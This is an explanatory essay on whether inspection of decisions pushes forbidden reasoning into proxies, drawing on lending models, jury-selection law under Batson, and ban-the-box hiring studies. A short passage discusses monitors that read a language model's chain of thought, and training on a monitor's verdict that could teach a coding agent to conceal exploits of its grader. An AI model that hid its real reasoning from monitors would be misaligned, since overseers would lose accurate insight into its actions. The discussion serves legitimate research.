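# Does Making Decision Logic Inspectable Push Forbidden Reasoning into Proxies?

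## What a proxy is and how to tell whether inspection created it

Laws and institutional rules often forbid basing a decision on certain facts about a person. An American lender, for example, may not consider an applicant's sex. A common way to enforce such a ban is inspection, in which somebody outside the decision examines the data that went into it, the reasons people give for it, or its results. People under inspection might stop using the forbidden fact. But they might instead reach much the same result using a permitted fact that correlates with it, or keep using the forbidden fact and leave it out of their explanations. Lawyers have met this problem in jury selection, hiring, insurance, university admissions, lending and advertising. It has recently come up with language models, whose written reasoning people and other programs read for signs of misconduct.

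*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) works through a case in which a bank wants to lend to people with high incomes. The bank trains a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) to predict income from personal records. The law forbids using sex, so the bank deletes that column before training, and an examiner would not find sex in the list of inputs. But the tree's first question is about relationship status, and two of the possible answers, "husband" and "wife", indicate a person's sex.

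The tree alone can't show whether the effort to comply created this stand-in for sex. Relationship status may predict income independently of sex, and a tree with access to the sex column might also have tested it first. Datta and colleagues compared their tree with a repaired version of it, not with a tree that had access to that column. Even if deleting the column did make the difference, we would still need to show that the examiner had anything to do with the deletion, since a bank might delete the column because the law requires it, even if nobody inspects the model.

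### Two legal rules and two ways around them

A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law forbids a decision to turn on. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a forbidden one and influences the decision for that reason. ("Feature" here means any recorded fact that a decision can draw on.)

American law forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose. It also forbids disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. Lawyers elsewhere call these direct and indirect discrimination. The legal philosopher Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, points out that disparate treatment carries a heavy burden of justification and disparate impact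 a considerably lighter one. How much lighter is disputed. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, describes the usual defence, business necessity, as so watered down that it covers almost anything that furthers a firm's goals. The rules also change, as the federal lending rules did in 2026.

Calling a feature a proxy can therefore move a case from the lighter burden to the heavier one. The leading constitutional decision is *Feeney*, from 1979. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Supreme Court held that the preference would amount to sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, and not merely "in spite of" that effect. So the same feature, with the same effect, could count as sex discrimination or not, depending on why the legislature adopted it.

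A decision-maker can appear to respect a ban on an input while defeating it in two ways. In substitution, the decision-maker drops the forbidden input and a correlated input takes over its role. In concealment, the forbidden input still drives the decision, but the decision-maker leaves it out of the stated reasons. We can tell them apart by imagining a loan file in which only the applicant's sex is changed. If the bank has substituted relationship status for sex, its decision stays the same because sex no longer enters into it, but if a loan officer is secretly weighing sex, the decision may change. The two can occur together. A bank that uses zip codes to avoid Black applicants, but cites property values as its reason, has substituted zip code for race and concealed why.

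### When a feature stands in for a trait

Datta and colleagues say a model makes proxy use of a trait when some quantity inside the model is strongly associated with the trait and causally influences the output. An imaginary bank that sorts applicants by zip code, where the zip codes divide people by race, meets both conditions. A bank that groups zip codes in a way unrelated to race, such as whether they are suburban, fails the first condition because nothing in its decisions depends on race, even though it could have worked out applicants' race from its data. A third bank offers loans to people in mostly white zip codes, then adds people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably turn one down. Its offers show no association with race, but an intermediate step in the calculation still sorts people by race and helps decide who gets an offer.

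A proxy must both predict the trait and be predicted by it. Tschantz illustrates this with a gym. The locker room a person uses reveals their sex, and their sex reveals the locker room. The particular locker they use also reveals their sex, but their sex is a poor predictor of which locker they use. The locker room is therefore a proxy and the locker is not, although a model could compute the locker room from the locker and so acquire a proxy. Without the two-way requirement, nearly every machine-learned model would count as using a proxy, because a rich enough set of inputs will predict almost any trait.

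Both conditions come in degrees. Datta and colleagues score association from 0, where the two quantities are independent, to 1, where each determines the other. They score influence as the probability that the output changes when the suspect quantity is replaced with its value for another randomly drawn person. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson extended the approach to linear regression, which models an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs.

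Observing a model from the outside may not be enough to find its proxies. Datta and colleagues report a proof that no definition of proxy use can satisfy four modest requirements at once if it considers only the function a model computes and ignores how the program computes it. One requirement is that proxy use should persist when a program replaces an input with a perfect predictor of that input, but the proxy may cancel out when the program is reduced to a single function. Their method therefore analyzes the program's text piece by piece. It assumes that the owner is not trying to evade detection, and it can miss many weak proxies that have a large effect only in combination. These limitations matter little for a small decision tree at a cooperative bank, but they do matter for a lender with something to hide or for a large neural network.

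Association and influence together may still not be enough to make a feature a proxy. Tschantz surveyed existing definitions and found that they variously rely on correlations, causes and intentions. Correlation alone is a weak test, partly because it depends on the population. A feature might correlate with race in the United States as a whole, but not in Georgia, and then correlate with it again in Atlanta. Correlation can also count features that don't seem to be proxies. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia should use it, but nobody would naturally say that the model is using the test in place of race. The model doesn't use the test because of its correlation with race. Tschantz calls use that does have this link "capacity induced", meaning that the feature is used because it can track the trait. The definition of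 a proxy above requires the same link with the words "for that reason".

His survey also describes substitution, the relation that matters most for judging inspection. He says that a proxy substitutes for the trait when the model uses the proxy because it doesn't use the trait. The two relations usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Some training methods put weight on every feature that helps, so they would use the proxy whether or not they could also use the trait, and there is no substitution. Conversely, a firm forbidden to use a trait may fall back on a more expensive predictor that has no correlation with the trait, in which case the ban has changed the firm's method and removed the forbidden information.

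Tschantz does not settle on one definition of "proxy". He thinks the term names a cluster of related concerns, and that a strict attempt to eliminate all proxies would either adopt an artificially narrow meaning or rule out almost all classification. Hellman agrees that several descriptive accounts are plausible and shows where each one fails. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, have the neatest test. Their example is a life insurer that may not use genetic information but whose algorithm detects who belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims because it tracks the genes, and it would stop predicting them if one controlled for the genes. Hellman objects that zip codes would still predict loan repayment after one controlled for race, because they also track wealth and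 income, so this test would not count them as proxies. That objection depends on how strictly one reads the test. In a passage that Tschantz quotes, Prince and Schwarcz require only that a feature's usefulness derive "at least in part" from its link with the protected group, and on that reading zip codes may well qualify.

Other accounts define a proxy by history or by purpose. On the historical account, zip code is a proxy for race because past discrimination explains the correlation between them. This account works well for zip codes but poorly for the Facebook group, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a perfectly just society. On the account in *Feeney*, intention is what makes something a proxy, so neither the insurer's algorithm nor the bank's uses one.

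Hellman suggests that this disagreement is really about when the law should treat a feature as if it were the trait itself. She argues that answering this requires knowing why the law protects the trait and what it means to discriminate "because of" it. For example, a manager named Jack might sincerely reject race as a consideration but unconsciously see a Black applicant as less qualified and hire a white one. Jack has discriminated on the basis of race if "because of race" refers to what caused his decision, but not if it refers to what he took to be his reasons. Hellman prefers the causal reading. She notes that on the other reading, a machine-learning system would hardly ever use a proxy, because it has no reasons of its own, and only a human who told it to look for proxies could introduce one.

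This section does not need to settle the legal dispute. Only the causal reading is usable for judging the effects of inspection, because the alternative defines substitution in a way that a machine could almost never meet, however much its output depends on the forbidden information.

### The arithmetic of a dropped input

A small calculation shows how a proxy can gain weight with nobody intending it. Half of a population has a protected trait, written s = 1, and the other half has s = 0. There is also a permitted clue, x, which equals 1 for 80% of the people with the trait and 30% of the people without it. The outcome that the model should predict is

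y = 2x + 6s.

The clue is worth 2 points and the trait 6. With both in the model, the average gap between the groups is 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) + 6 = 7.

Now delete s and fit the model again using x alone. Of the 55% of people who have the clue, 40 points' worth also have the trait, so a person with x = 1 has a 73% chance of having it. Of the 45% without the clue, 10 points' worth have the trait, a chance of 22%. Moving from x = 0 to x = 1 therefore raises the probability of the trait by about 0.505, and the trait is worth 6 points. The fitted weight on x picks up the difference:

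2 + 6 × 0.505 ≈ 5.03.

Economists call this omitted-variable bias. The clue's coefficient now includes both its own effect and part of the missing trait's effect. The average gap between the groups is 5.03 × 0.5, or about 2.52.

To measure how much of that gap comes from the substitution, we need to know what the clue would have contributed by itself. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method for removing such proxy effects, and Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, adapted it to predicting defendants' behaviour before trial. The method first fits the model with the trait included, so that the clue gets its proper weight of 2. It then makes predictions using the same value of s for everybody, usually the population average, which here is 0.5. The prediction becomes 2x + 3. Two people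 with the same clue get the same score whatever their trait, and the gap between the groups falls to 1. The proxy effect is the difference between 2.52 and 1, or about 1.52.

| Model | Prediction | Average gap between groups | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait and clue | 2x + 6s | 7 | 0 |
| Trait deleted, model refitted | 1.33 + 5.03x | 2.52 | 6.73 |
| Fitted with the trait, then one value of s for everyone | 3 + 2x | 1 | 9 |
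| Trait and clue both deleted | 4.1 | 0 | 12.99 |

Deleting the trait removed most of the 6 points it used to contribute to the gap. The clue brings back about 1.52 of them, roughly a quarter. In a model with a single clue, the share that comes back equals the square of the correlation between clue and trait, and that correlation is about 0.50 here. The clue would restore all 6 points if it matched the trait perfectly and almost none if the correlation were weak. How much forbidden information moves into a proxy thus depends heavily on what the decision-maker is still allowed to see.

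Yang and Dobbie use the same 80% and 30% in an example with 100 imaginary defendants, half of them Black, where the clue is a criminal record and the outcome is failure to appear in court. A record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk when the model includes race and 70.7 when it doesn't. The average racial gap in predicted risk is 60 points when the model uses race directly, 35 when it only omits race, and 27 after the correction.

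Deleting the correlates as well would, in the small example, give everybody the same score of 4.1 and nearly double the error compared with the model that kept x. Real data make deletion even harder. Yang and Dobbie argue that nearly every available input in criminal justice correlates with race, so consistent deletion could leave no inputs at all. Actual practice is inconsistent. The US Parole Commission dropped employment and education from its risk score as too closely tied to race, but kept prior convictions, which also correlate with it. Hellman describes the practical problem as a regress. If zip codes are forbidden, the algorithm finds another feature that correlates with race, perhaps slightly less well, and if that one is forbidden, it finds the next. The system has no intent to discriminate. It uses these features because the protected trait helps predict the target.

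The corrected model is less accurate than the one that simply omits the trait, as the table shows, because it does not use the clue's link with s. It still leaves a gap wherever the groups differ in the clue itself, and it does nothing about past discrimination that the clue already reflects, as when biased policing has shaped arrest records. The correction also requires the modeller to use the trait that the law says to ignore. Yang and Dobbie argue that the fitting step uses race in order to treat individuals alike, and that the method should therefore survive constitutional review. As far as they know, nobody uses it in practice, which they attribute to the perceived legal prohibition. An inspector who checks only whether race appears anywhere in the process would reject the corrected model and pass the one that omits race, even though the corrected model has the smaller proxy effect.

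A search for proxies may not distinguish those two models either. By the measures of Datta and colleagues, the clue has an association with the trait of about 0.11 and an influence of about 0.50 in both the refitted and the corrected model, because their influence measure records whether the output changes but not by how much. Comparing fits with and without the trait does distinguish them, because the clue's weight is 5.03 in one and 2 in the other. Tschantz discusses this comparison as a general test for substitution and warns about its limits. If two features are exact copies of each other, ridge regression, a common fitting method, gives each a weight of 0.5 when both are included and a weight of 1 when only one is. By this test, each feature would count as a proxy for the other, and deciding which one is the proxy takes knowledge of the subject.

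### Three kinds of inspection

With a language model, the forbidden consideration is usually a plan or a motive, and the inspector can often read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it works towards an answer or action. Developers commonly train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. A monitor is a person or another model that reads a system's reasoning or actions to flag misconduct, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. If developers also feed the monitor's verdict back into the grade, as researchers did in an experiment with a coding agent, inspection helps to shape the system being inspected. Training can produce this adjustment by selection alone, without the model understanding the rules, whereas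 a loan officer who learns what examiners dislike may adjust because he or she understands them.

"Inspection" covers three activities, and they leave different openings.

Inspecting inputs shows what information the decision-maker had. It is good at catching open use of a protected trait, and a decision-maker who lacks the information can't be concealing its use. But it misses substitution unless the inspector also measures what the remaining inputs reveal about the trait, as with the bank that deleted sex but kept "husband" and "wife".

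Inspecting stated reasons means examining an account of the decision, such as a lawyer's explanation for rejecting a juror, a lender's letter to a rejected applicant or a model's chain of thought. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a chain of thought may help produce the answer. This kind of inspection allows concealment, because the stated reason can differ from the one that drove the decision. It also allows substitution if the inspector accepts any reason that doesn't mention the trait.

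Inspection of outcomes compares results across groups. It doesn't depend on anyone being candid, and it can detect the effects of both substitution and concealment. It can't show which of them is at work, or whether either is, since groups may differ in things that properly bear on the decision. It can also miss a proxy, as with the bank that padded its offers with uninterested applicants. Datta and colleagues found a milder instance in the promotion rules behind *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about an employer's promotion exams. The rule as a whole had an association with minority status of 0.044, while its separate branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. Those differences are small, but a passing lieutenant's grade perfectly predicted that the candidate was not from a minority, and the combined figure didn't show this.

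### The test for blaming inspection

Inspection causes a shift into proxies only if the shift would not have happened without inspection under the same ban and the same goal. The goal has to stay fixed because a lender that starts seeking a different kind of customer will weigh zip codes differently whether or not an examiner inspects its decisions.

The claim that inspection created a proxy nearly always has two rival explanations. The ban alone may have caused the shift, as in the worked regression, where the weight on the clue rises from 2 to 5.03 without any inspector, because the trait is deleted while accuracy is still pursued. Or the proxy may have been in use all along, and inspection only revealed it. If we could observe how heavily a decision relies on the permitted feature under three conditions, the explanations would predict different patterns.

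| Explanation | No ban, no inspection | Ban, no inspection | Ban with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy was always in use | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| The ban caused the shift | Light | Heavy | Heavy |
| Inspection caused the shift | Light | Light | Heavy |

The middle column is decisive, but it is the hardest to observe. The law that forbids a reason often also gives somebody the power to ask about reasons, so the ban and the inspection tend to start together. Either one could then explain a shift between "before" and "after".

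The middle column is also ambiguous. Suppose the bank would have secretly kept using the sex column, and deleted it only because an examiner might look. Its reliance on relationship status then rises because of inspection, and the test correctly attributes the rise to inspection. But inspection had this effect by enforcing the ban, and any other successful enforcement would have done the same. A more serious objection to inspection itself would be that the decision-maker moves to a proxy because it looks better to the person reading the file. Evidence that the shift occurs only in what the inspector can see would suggest this.

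Testing for concealment requires the same comparison with a different measurement. When a forbidden reason disappears from the explanations, it may or may not still affect the decision, so one has to test the decision itself, for instance by changing the trait and holding everything else constant. An experimenter can do this directly with a language model by editing the name on a job application, running the model again, and comparing the results. Nobody can rerun a jury selection with one juror's race changed, so evidence about human decision-makers has to come from places where a rule changed and the inspection stayed the same, or the reverse.

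## Jury selection: lawyers who must give a race-neutral reason

American lawyers can remove prospective jurors in two ways. They can make any number of challenges for cause, but must persuade the judge each time that the person is biased. Each side also has a limited number of peremptory strikes, which traditionally need no reason. Peremptory strikes let lawyers act on suspicions they can't prove. They also let lawyers remove people because of their race, and until 1986 defendants had almost no way to stop this.

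The Supreme Court said in *Swain v. Alabama* (1965) that prosecutors could not systematically use strikes to keep Black people off juries. But a defendant had to prove a pattern over many cases, and the Court required very strong proof. In the county where Swain stood trial, more than a quarter of the people eligible for jury service were Black, yet no Black person had sat on a jury for 15 years (Sommers, 2009, *On the Obstacles to Jury Diversity*). The Court did not accept this as proof.

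In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court let defendants rely on what happened in their own trial to show discrimination in jury selection. Batson's prosecutor had used four of six strikes to remove all four Black people in the pool. Under the Court's procedure, the defendant first points to facts suggesting that the prosecutor struck somebody because of race. The prosecutor must then give a race-neutral explanation, and can't simply affirm his good faith or say that Black jurors would side with a Black defendant. Finally, the judge decides whether the strike was purposeful discrimination, which usually depends on whether the explanation is sincere. The Court later extended the rule to defence lawyers and to strikes based on sex.

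The second step soon became very easy to pass. In Katen's account of *Purkett v. Elem*, a prosecutor had struck two Black men, saying that one had long, unkempt hair and that both had suspicious-looking moustaches and goatees. A federal appeals court required a reason plausibly related to the men's ability to serve as jurors, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1995. Any explanation now counts as neutral unless discriminatory intent is inherent in it, and the judge considers whether it is persuasive only at the third step. The dissent objected that even a "silly or superstitious" reason would now do. A judge may still disbelieve such a reason, but that means finding that the lawyer discriminated and covered it up, which judges are reluctant to do.

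### When race is the only difference

In *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, Sommers and Norton (2007) invented two jurors and swapped their races to isolate the effect of race on strikes. Researchers now swap names in a similar way to look for unstated bias in language models. The study's participants were 90 college students, 81 law students and 28 practising lawyers. Each played the prosecutor in the trial of a Black man for robbery and aggravated assault, and the prosecution's case relied heavily on DNA evidence.

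The participants had one strike left and two men to choose from. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other was an advertising executive who distrusted statistics, so a prosecutor had some reason to worry about either. Each participant was randomly assigned to read about a Black journalist and a white executive or the reverse.

In *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, Morrison reports that participants struck the journalist 77% of the time when he was Black and 53% when he was white. For the executive, the figures were 47% and 23%. Everybody had to strike one of the two men, so both pairs of figures show the same difference of 24 percentage points. Assuming race never pushed anyone towards striking the white man, reversing the men's races would have changed the choices of about a quarter of the participants. The effect was clear among both groups of students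 but only marginally significant among the small number of lawyers.

The participants rarely mentioned race when explaining their decisions. Of them, 96% gave either the journalist's familiarity with police misconduct or the executive's doubts about statistics as their most important reason. This is concealment rather than substitution, because changing only race changed the decisions. Neither the journalism nor the scepticism could have been a proxy for race, because the experimenters had assigned race independently of both. Some participants may not have known that race had influenced them.

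Sommers and Norton concluded that people are reluctant to admit the influence of race even when they know nothing of the legal restrictions. This silence about race therefore shouldn't be blamed on the *Batson* procedure, since ordinary embarrassment may be enough to explain it.

Two other experiments tested the effect of reminding people of the ban. In *Bias in jury selection* (Norton, Sommers and Brauner, 2007), students acted as prosecutors in the case of a woman accused of murdering her abusive husband. They struck women more often than men and justified it by citing other facts about the juror, such as her occupation. Explicit instructions not to consider sex did not remove the bias, and the justifications became more elaborate.

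Kennard (2011), in *Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Race-Based Peremptory Challenges*, got a different result with 171 working prosecutors. She presented modified versions of the journalist and the executive as prospective jurors in an assault case with a Black defendant and a white victim, and warned some of the prosecutors that *Batson* forbids strikes based on race.

| How often participants struck the journalist | Journalist Black | Journalist white |
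|---|---|---|
| Sommers and Norton, students and lawyers | 77% | 53% |
| Kennard, prosecutors without the warning | 55% | 82% |
| Kennard, prosecutors with the warning | 78% | 78% |

Her unwarned prosecutors were more willing to strike the white journalist than the Black one. The warning removed the gap, mainly by making prosecutors more willing to strike the Black journalist. None gave race as a reason. These results are hard to interpret, because prosecutors who see a Black man and a white man in the same questionnaire may guess that it tests for racial bias and favor the Black man. If so, the study is weak evidence of what they do in court. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was also smaller than it sounds, since half of the unwarned prosecutors reported afterwards that they had been warned, presumably because they already had *Batson* in mind.

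### Strikes in real trials

Evidence from actual trials is mostly consistent with Sommers and Norton. In *A Stubborn Legacy*, Grosso and O'Brien (2012) examined 7,421 decisions by North Carolina prosecutors to strike or keep a juror, drawn from 173 capital proceedings over the two decades after *Batson*. Prosecutors struck eligible Black jurors at about 2.5 times the rate of other eligible jurors.

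The disparity did not shrink when Grosso and O'Brien controlled for hesitation about the death penalty and other facts, such as a juror's experience with crime. Prosecutors may lawfully strike jurors who hesitate about the death penalty, and such hesitation may be more common among Black jurors, so it could have explained the disparity. However, a transcript doesn't capture everything a lawyer sees. The study also covers only defendants still on death row in 2010, so the figure of 2.5 may not apply to ordinary trials.

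Rose (1999), in *The Peremptory Challenge Accused of Race or Gender Discrimination?*, observed only 13 ordinary felony trials. Overall, she found no association between race and selection for the jury. But prosecutors used 60% of their strikes on Black people, who made up 32% of the pool, while defence lawyers used 87% of theirs on white people, who made up 68%. These strikes offset each other, so an inspector who compared only the pool with the seated juries would have found no racial disparity.

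A study of 317 capital murder trials in Philadelphia from 1981 to 1997 covers years before and after *Batson*. David Baldus and his colleagues found that prosecutors struck 51% of the Black jurors they had a chance to strike and 26% of comparable non-Black jurors. Sommers quotes their conclusion that *Batson* "had no effect whatever" on prosecutors' strikes against Black jurors. Grosso and O'Brien modelled their own study on the Philadelphia one, yet wrote that they knew of no study that directly assessed *Batson*'s effectiveness, for instance by comparing strike rates before and after. The Philadelphia results over time are therefore best treated as suggestive evidence of *Batson*'s effect.

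For California, the best-known figures come from *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (2020), a study of appeals by Berkeley Law's Death Penalty Clinic. The Daily Journal's *A jury of one's peers* summarises them as showing that Black jurors face strikes 72% of the time and white jurors less than 0.5% of the time. Those numbers make sense only as shares of the appealed cases, so they reflect whose removal defence lawyers dispute rather than how often prosecutors strike each group. The appeals courts found that the trial judge had wrongly rejected an objection in only about 2.5% of cases.

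### The reasons lawyers give

Courts have accepted a fairly consistent set of race-neutral explanations. Kennard describes a review of 184 federal appeals from 2002 to 2006 in which judges accepted 79% of the explanations lawyers offered, including a juror's body language, a criminal record in the family and limited life experience. An earlier survey of published decisions, which Grosso and O'Brien cite, found that just over half of the explanations rested on some kind of group stereotype.

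A relative's criminal record could be a proxy for race. Grosso and O'Brien cite an estimate that 32% of Black men will go to prison at some point, far more than the share of white men, so a prosecutor who strikes everybody with a relative in prison will remove Black jurors disproportionately. If he also applies this rule to white jurors, and adopted it because he thinks such people distrust the police, there is little legal basis for objecting. If he adopted it because it removes Black jurors, he is deliberately using it as a proxy for race. If he invokes it only when the juror is Black, he is concealing a decision based on race. Comparing the jurors he struck with those he kept can expose the third case but can't distinguish the first two.

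Body language is harder to check, because the transcript rarely records it. A lawyer's impression of it may also depend on the juror's race. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in *Batson* that a prosecutor's racism, conscious or not, could lead him to see a Black juror as "sullen" or "distant" when he would not have seen a white juror who acted the same way as such.

Proxies also serve a different purpose here than in a lending model. A lawyer can usually see a juror's race and doesn't need a proxy to infer it, but a proxy can give the lawyer a reason to offer the judge that doesn't mention race. The Death Penalty Information Center, in *He Looks a Little Like the Defendant*, reports that a North Carolina court found prosecutors using neighbourhood, group membership and attendance at a historically Black college as proxies for race.

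Some prosecutors have prepared race-neutral reasons in advance. According to Racist Roots, a 1994 training by the state's Conference of District Attorneys suggested striking jurors for reasons such as "air of defiance" and "lack of eye contact". Morrison quotes one trial lawyer as saying "we all know that pretext is the name of the game here". This is the best evidence that inspection changed anything, since lawyers who never have to give reasons don't need to prepare them. But it is evidence about what lawyers say, and in Philadelphia, at least, their strikes don't seem to have changed.

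### Rules that stop asking about intent

Washington State's Supreme Court adopted General Rule 37 in 2018 because, as it explains in *State v. Hogan*, federal law had failed to prevent race discrimination in jury selection. Under the rule, a judge asks whether an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor in the strike, and doesn't have to find that the lawyer meant to discriminate.

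California followed with a 2020 statute, AB 3070, which has governed criminal trials since January 2022. San Luis Obispo County's *AB 3070 Training Bulletin* (2022) lists the main changes. The objecting lawyer no longer has to make an initial showing, so any objection requires the other side to give its reasons. The judge no longer has to find purposeful discrimination, and instead asks whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would view the juror's membership in a protected group as a factor in the strike.

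Both rules also require judges to presume that certain reasons are invalid. California's list, in *Section 231.7* of its Code of Civil Procedure (2024), includes distrust of the police, a close relationship with somebody who has been arrested or convicted, the juror's neighbourhood, and receipt of state benefits. To overcome the presumption, the lawyer must show by clear and convincing evidence that the reason is unrelated to bias and bears on whether the juror can be fair. Reasons based on demeanour, such as inattention or lack of eye contact, fail unless somebody else confirms the behaviour, and in California that must be the judge.

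In effect, the legislature listed the likely proxies and pretexts and made both harder to use. Hellman's regress is the obvious worry, since a lawyer who can't cite a juror's neighbourhood can look for something else that correlates with race. The objective test partly addresses this because it applies to every reason, so an unlisted one can still fail. The drawback is that judges will sometimes disallow a strike that had nothing to do with race. A prosecutor may sincerely worry about a juror who distrusts the police, whatever the juror's race. *Using a Court Rule to Address Implicit Bias in Jury Selection*, which draws on exchanges with 21 people in Washington, records prosecutors' complaint that the changes were slanted against the state. Trial judges doubted that they could administer the rule.

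Evidence on how the rules have worked comes mostly from appeals. In Casemine's account of *State v. Bell*, a Washington court reviewed a strike against an allegedly inattentive juror, one of only two people of colour likely to be seated. The lawyer had kept several white jurors who had also lost track or needed questions repeated. Appeals courts in Washington now examine such strikes afresh instead of deferring to the trial judge, and they automatically reverse if they find a violation. In California, lawyers still offer reasons from the list "all too often", according to JAMS, a private mediation and arbitration firm. The Daily Journal counted fewer than a dozen published appellate decisions analysing the statute in its first years.

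These cases show that courts now disallow strikes they would once have allowed, but they can't show that lawyers strike fewer Black jurors. Courts were bound to find more violations once they stopped requiring proof of intent, and published appeals don't cover strikes that nobody objected to. Someone would have to count strikes before and after each rule took effect to find out whether lawyers changed their choices or only their explanations.

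The rules also leave open another way of removing jurors. A California appeals court held in 2023 that the statute doesn't apply to challenges for cause. It is unclear how much that matters, but such challenges can have a large racial effect. One kind, death qualification, excludes people whose views on the death penalty would keep them from applying the law. In 11 capital cases in Wake County, North Carolina, judges used it to remove 27% of Black prospective jurors and 12% of white ones, according to a study by O'Brien and Grosso cited in the Death Penalty Information Center's *What to Know*. These figures come from a state with neither rule, so they are not evidence that lawyers have switched methods.

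### What the duty to explain achieves

*Batson's Appellate Appeal and Trial Tribulations* defends *Batson*, arguing that critics misunderstand a doctrine that has real power on appeal, even if it accomplishes much less at trial. The argument depends on the record a prosecutor creates by explaining why he struck a juror. An appeals court can then check whether he kept white jurors to whom the same reason applied.

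The Supreme Court did this in *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), where prosecutors had struck 10 of 11 Black jurors. It also noted that prosecutors had described the death penalty more graphically to Black jurors, which may have shaped the answers the prosecutors then relied on. In *Snyder v. Louisiana* (2008), the prosecutor said that a student teacher would miss too much work, although a dean had written that his absence would cause no difficulty. The Court rejected the explanation and ruled for the defendant.

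*Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) is the most extreme case. One prosecutor tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same murders and struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors he could have struck. At the sixth trial he asked the five Black people he struck a total of 145 questions, and the eleven white people who served a total of 12. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. As recently as June 2025, a federal appeals court found purposeful discrimination in an Alabama case that had led to a death sentence in 1990, as Clarke (2025) reports in *Eleventh Circuit Overturns 1990 Alabama Death Sentence Over Racially Biased Jury Selection*.

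That defendant waited 35 years, and many others have never succeeded. A 2016 study of North Carolina appeals, also cited by the Death Penalty Information Center, covered 114 *Batson* claims that the courts decided on their merits. The courts had never found a substantive violation when the prosecutor gave a reason for striking a juror of colour.

*Batson* may also have deterred the most open kind of exclusion. Grosso and O'Brien summarise two *Dallas Morning News* studies of jury selection in the newspaper's county. The first found that Black people were largely excluded from juries in trials from 1983 and 1984. The second found that, in 2002, prosecutors were rejecting eligible Black jurors at more than twice the rate of white ones. That disparity is still large but may be an improvement, although the summaries use different measures and much besides *Batson* changed in Dallas over those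 years.

Neither *Batson*'s critics nor its defenders know how lawyers would strike jurors under the same ban if nobody could ask them for a reason, which is the comparison they need. The Supreme Court has never separated *Batson*'s ban from the duty to explain. The decision made it practical to challenge a race-based strike in a single trial and also created the duty, and each extension of the ban extended the duty too. The closest comparison is the period under *Swain*, when race-based strikes were banned but prosecutors seldom had to explain themselves. If the Philadelphia figures are right, prosecutors struck Black jurors just as heavily then as under *Batson*, and the duty to explain neither caused the disparity nor reduced it. But the comparison is weak because defendants could hardly ever enforce the ban under *Swain*.

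The experiments have the same gap, because Norton et al. and Kennard varied whether participants were reminded of the ban but asked all of them to justify their choice. A new experiment could remind everyone of the ban and tell only half of them, before they choose, that they will have to explain the strike to a judge.

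## Removing one input: criminal records in hiring and sex in European car insurance

Hiring and insurance come closer than jury selection to showing what a ban does by itself. In each field, a new rule took one fact away from people who had been using it, but did not make them explain their decisions more fully. If they then relied more on a correlated fact, closer inspection can't be the reason.

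### Employers who may not ask about criminal records

American job application forms often include a box for applicants to tick if they have a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws remove it. *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination* (Granik and Kulow, 2026) counts 37 states and more than 150 cities and counties with such laws. Most only delay the question. Employers in New Jersey may ask after the first interview, and those in New York City after making a conditional offer.

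Supporters expected the laws to help Black men in particular, because by one estimate 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else. But some economists warned that employers who can't see criminal records might use race to guess who has one, a practice known as statistical discrimination. Federal employment law forbids this even when the generalization is accurate.

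This substitution reverses the one in the bank example, where relationship status stood in for sex. Here race, which employers may never consider, stands in for the criminal record, which they could lawfully consider and still can at a later stage. Race is therefore not a proxy in the sense used so far, because a proxy is a permitted feature. An employer who makes this substitution has replaced a lawful screen with disparate treatment.

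Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, tested the warning by sending 15,220 fictitious job applications to chain stores, restaurants and similar businesses in New Jersey and New York City, some before each law took effect in 2015 and some after. The applicants were all men aged about 21 or 22, in pairs with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name, drawn at random from lists based on birth records. Agan and Starr randomly gave half of the applicants a minor felony conviction. They also varied whether each had a one-year gap in employment and whether he had a high school diploma or a GED (an equivalency certificate).

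Only about 37% of the applications sent before the laws took effect had a compulsory question about convictions. At these businesses, an applicant without a record was about 63% more likely to get a callback than one with a record, while race made almost no difference. The working paper gives these callback rates for the employers that then removed the question:

| Applicants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
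| Before the law, no record | 13.8% | 12.7% |
| Before the law, felony record | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| After the law, record hidden | 15.0% | 11.0% |

After the law, white applicants received callbacks at a higher rate than even white applicants without a record had before it. The rate for Black applicants was between the earlier rates for Black applicants with and without a record, so those with a record gained and those without one lost. In the published version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards.

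Something else, such as the season or the local job market, might have changed in the meantime, so Agan and Starr compared these employers with ones that had never asked about records. The racial gap shrank slightly at the employers that had never asked, from 2.7 to 2.2 percentage points, while it grew by 3.2 points at those that removed the question. The 3.7-point difference between these changes is their basic estimate of the laws' effect. They assume that without the laws, the gap would have followed the same trend in both groups. They had too little data from before the laws to check this, but they note in its support that company headquarters usually designed the forms while local managers chose whom to call.

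### What managers seem to have believed

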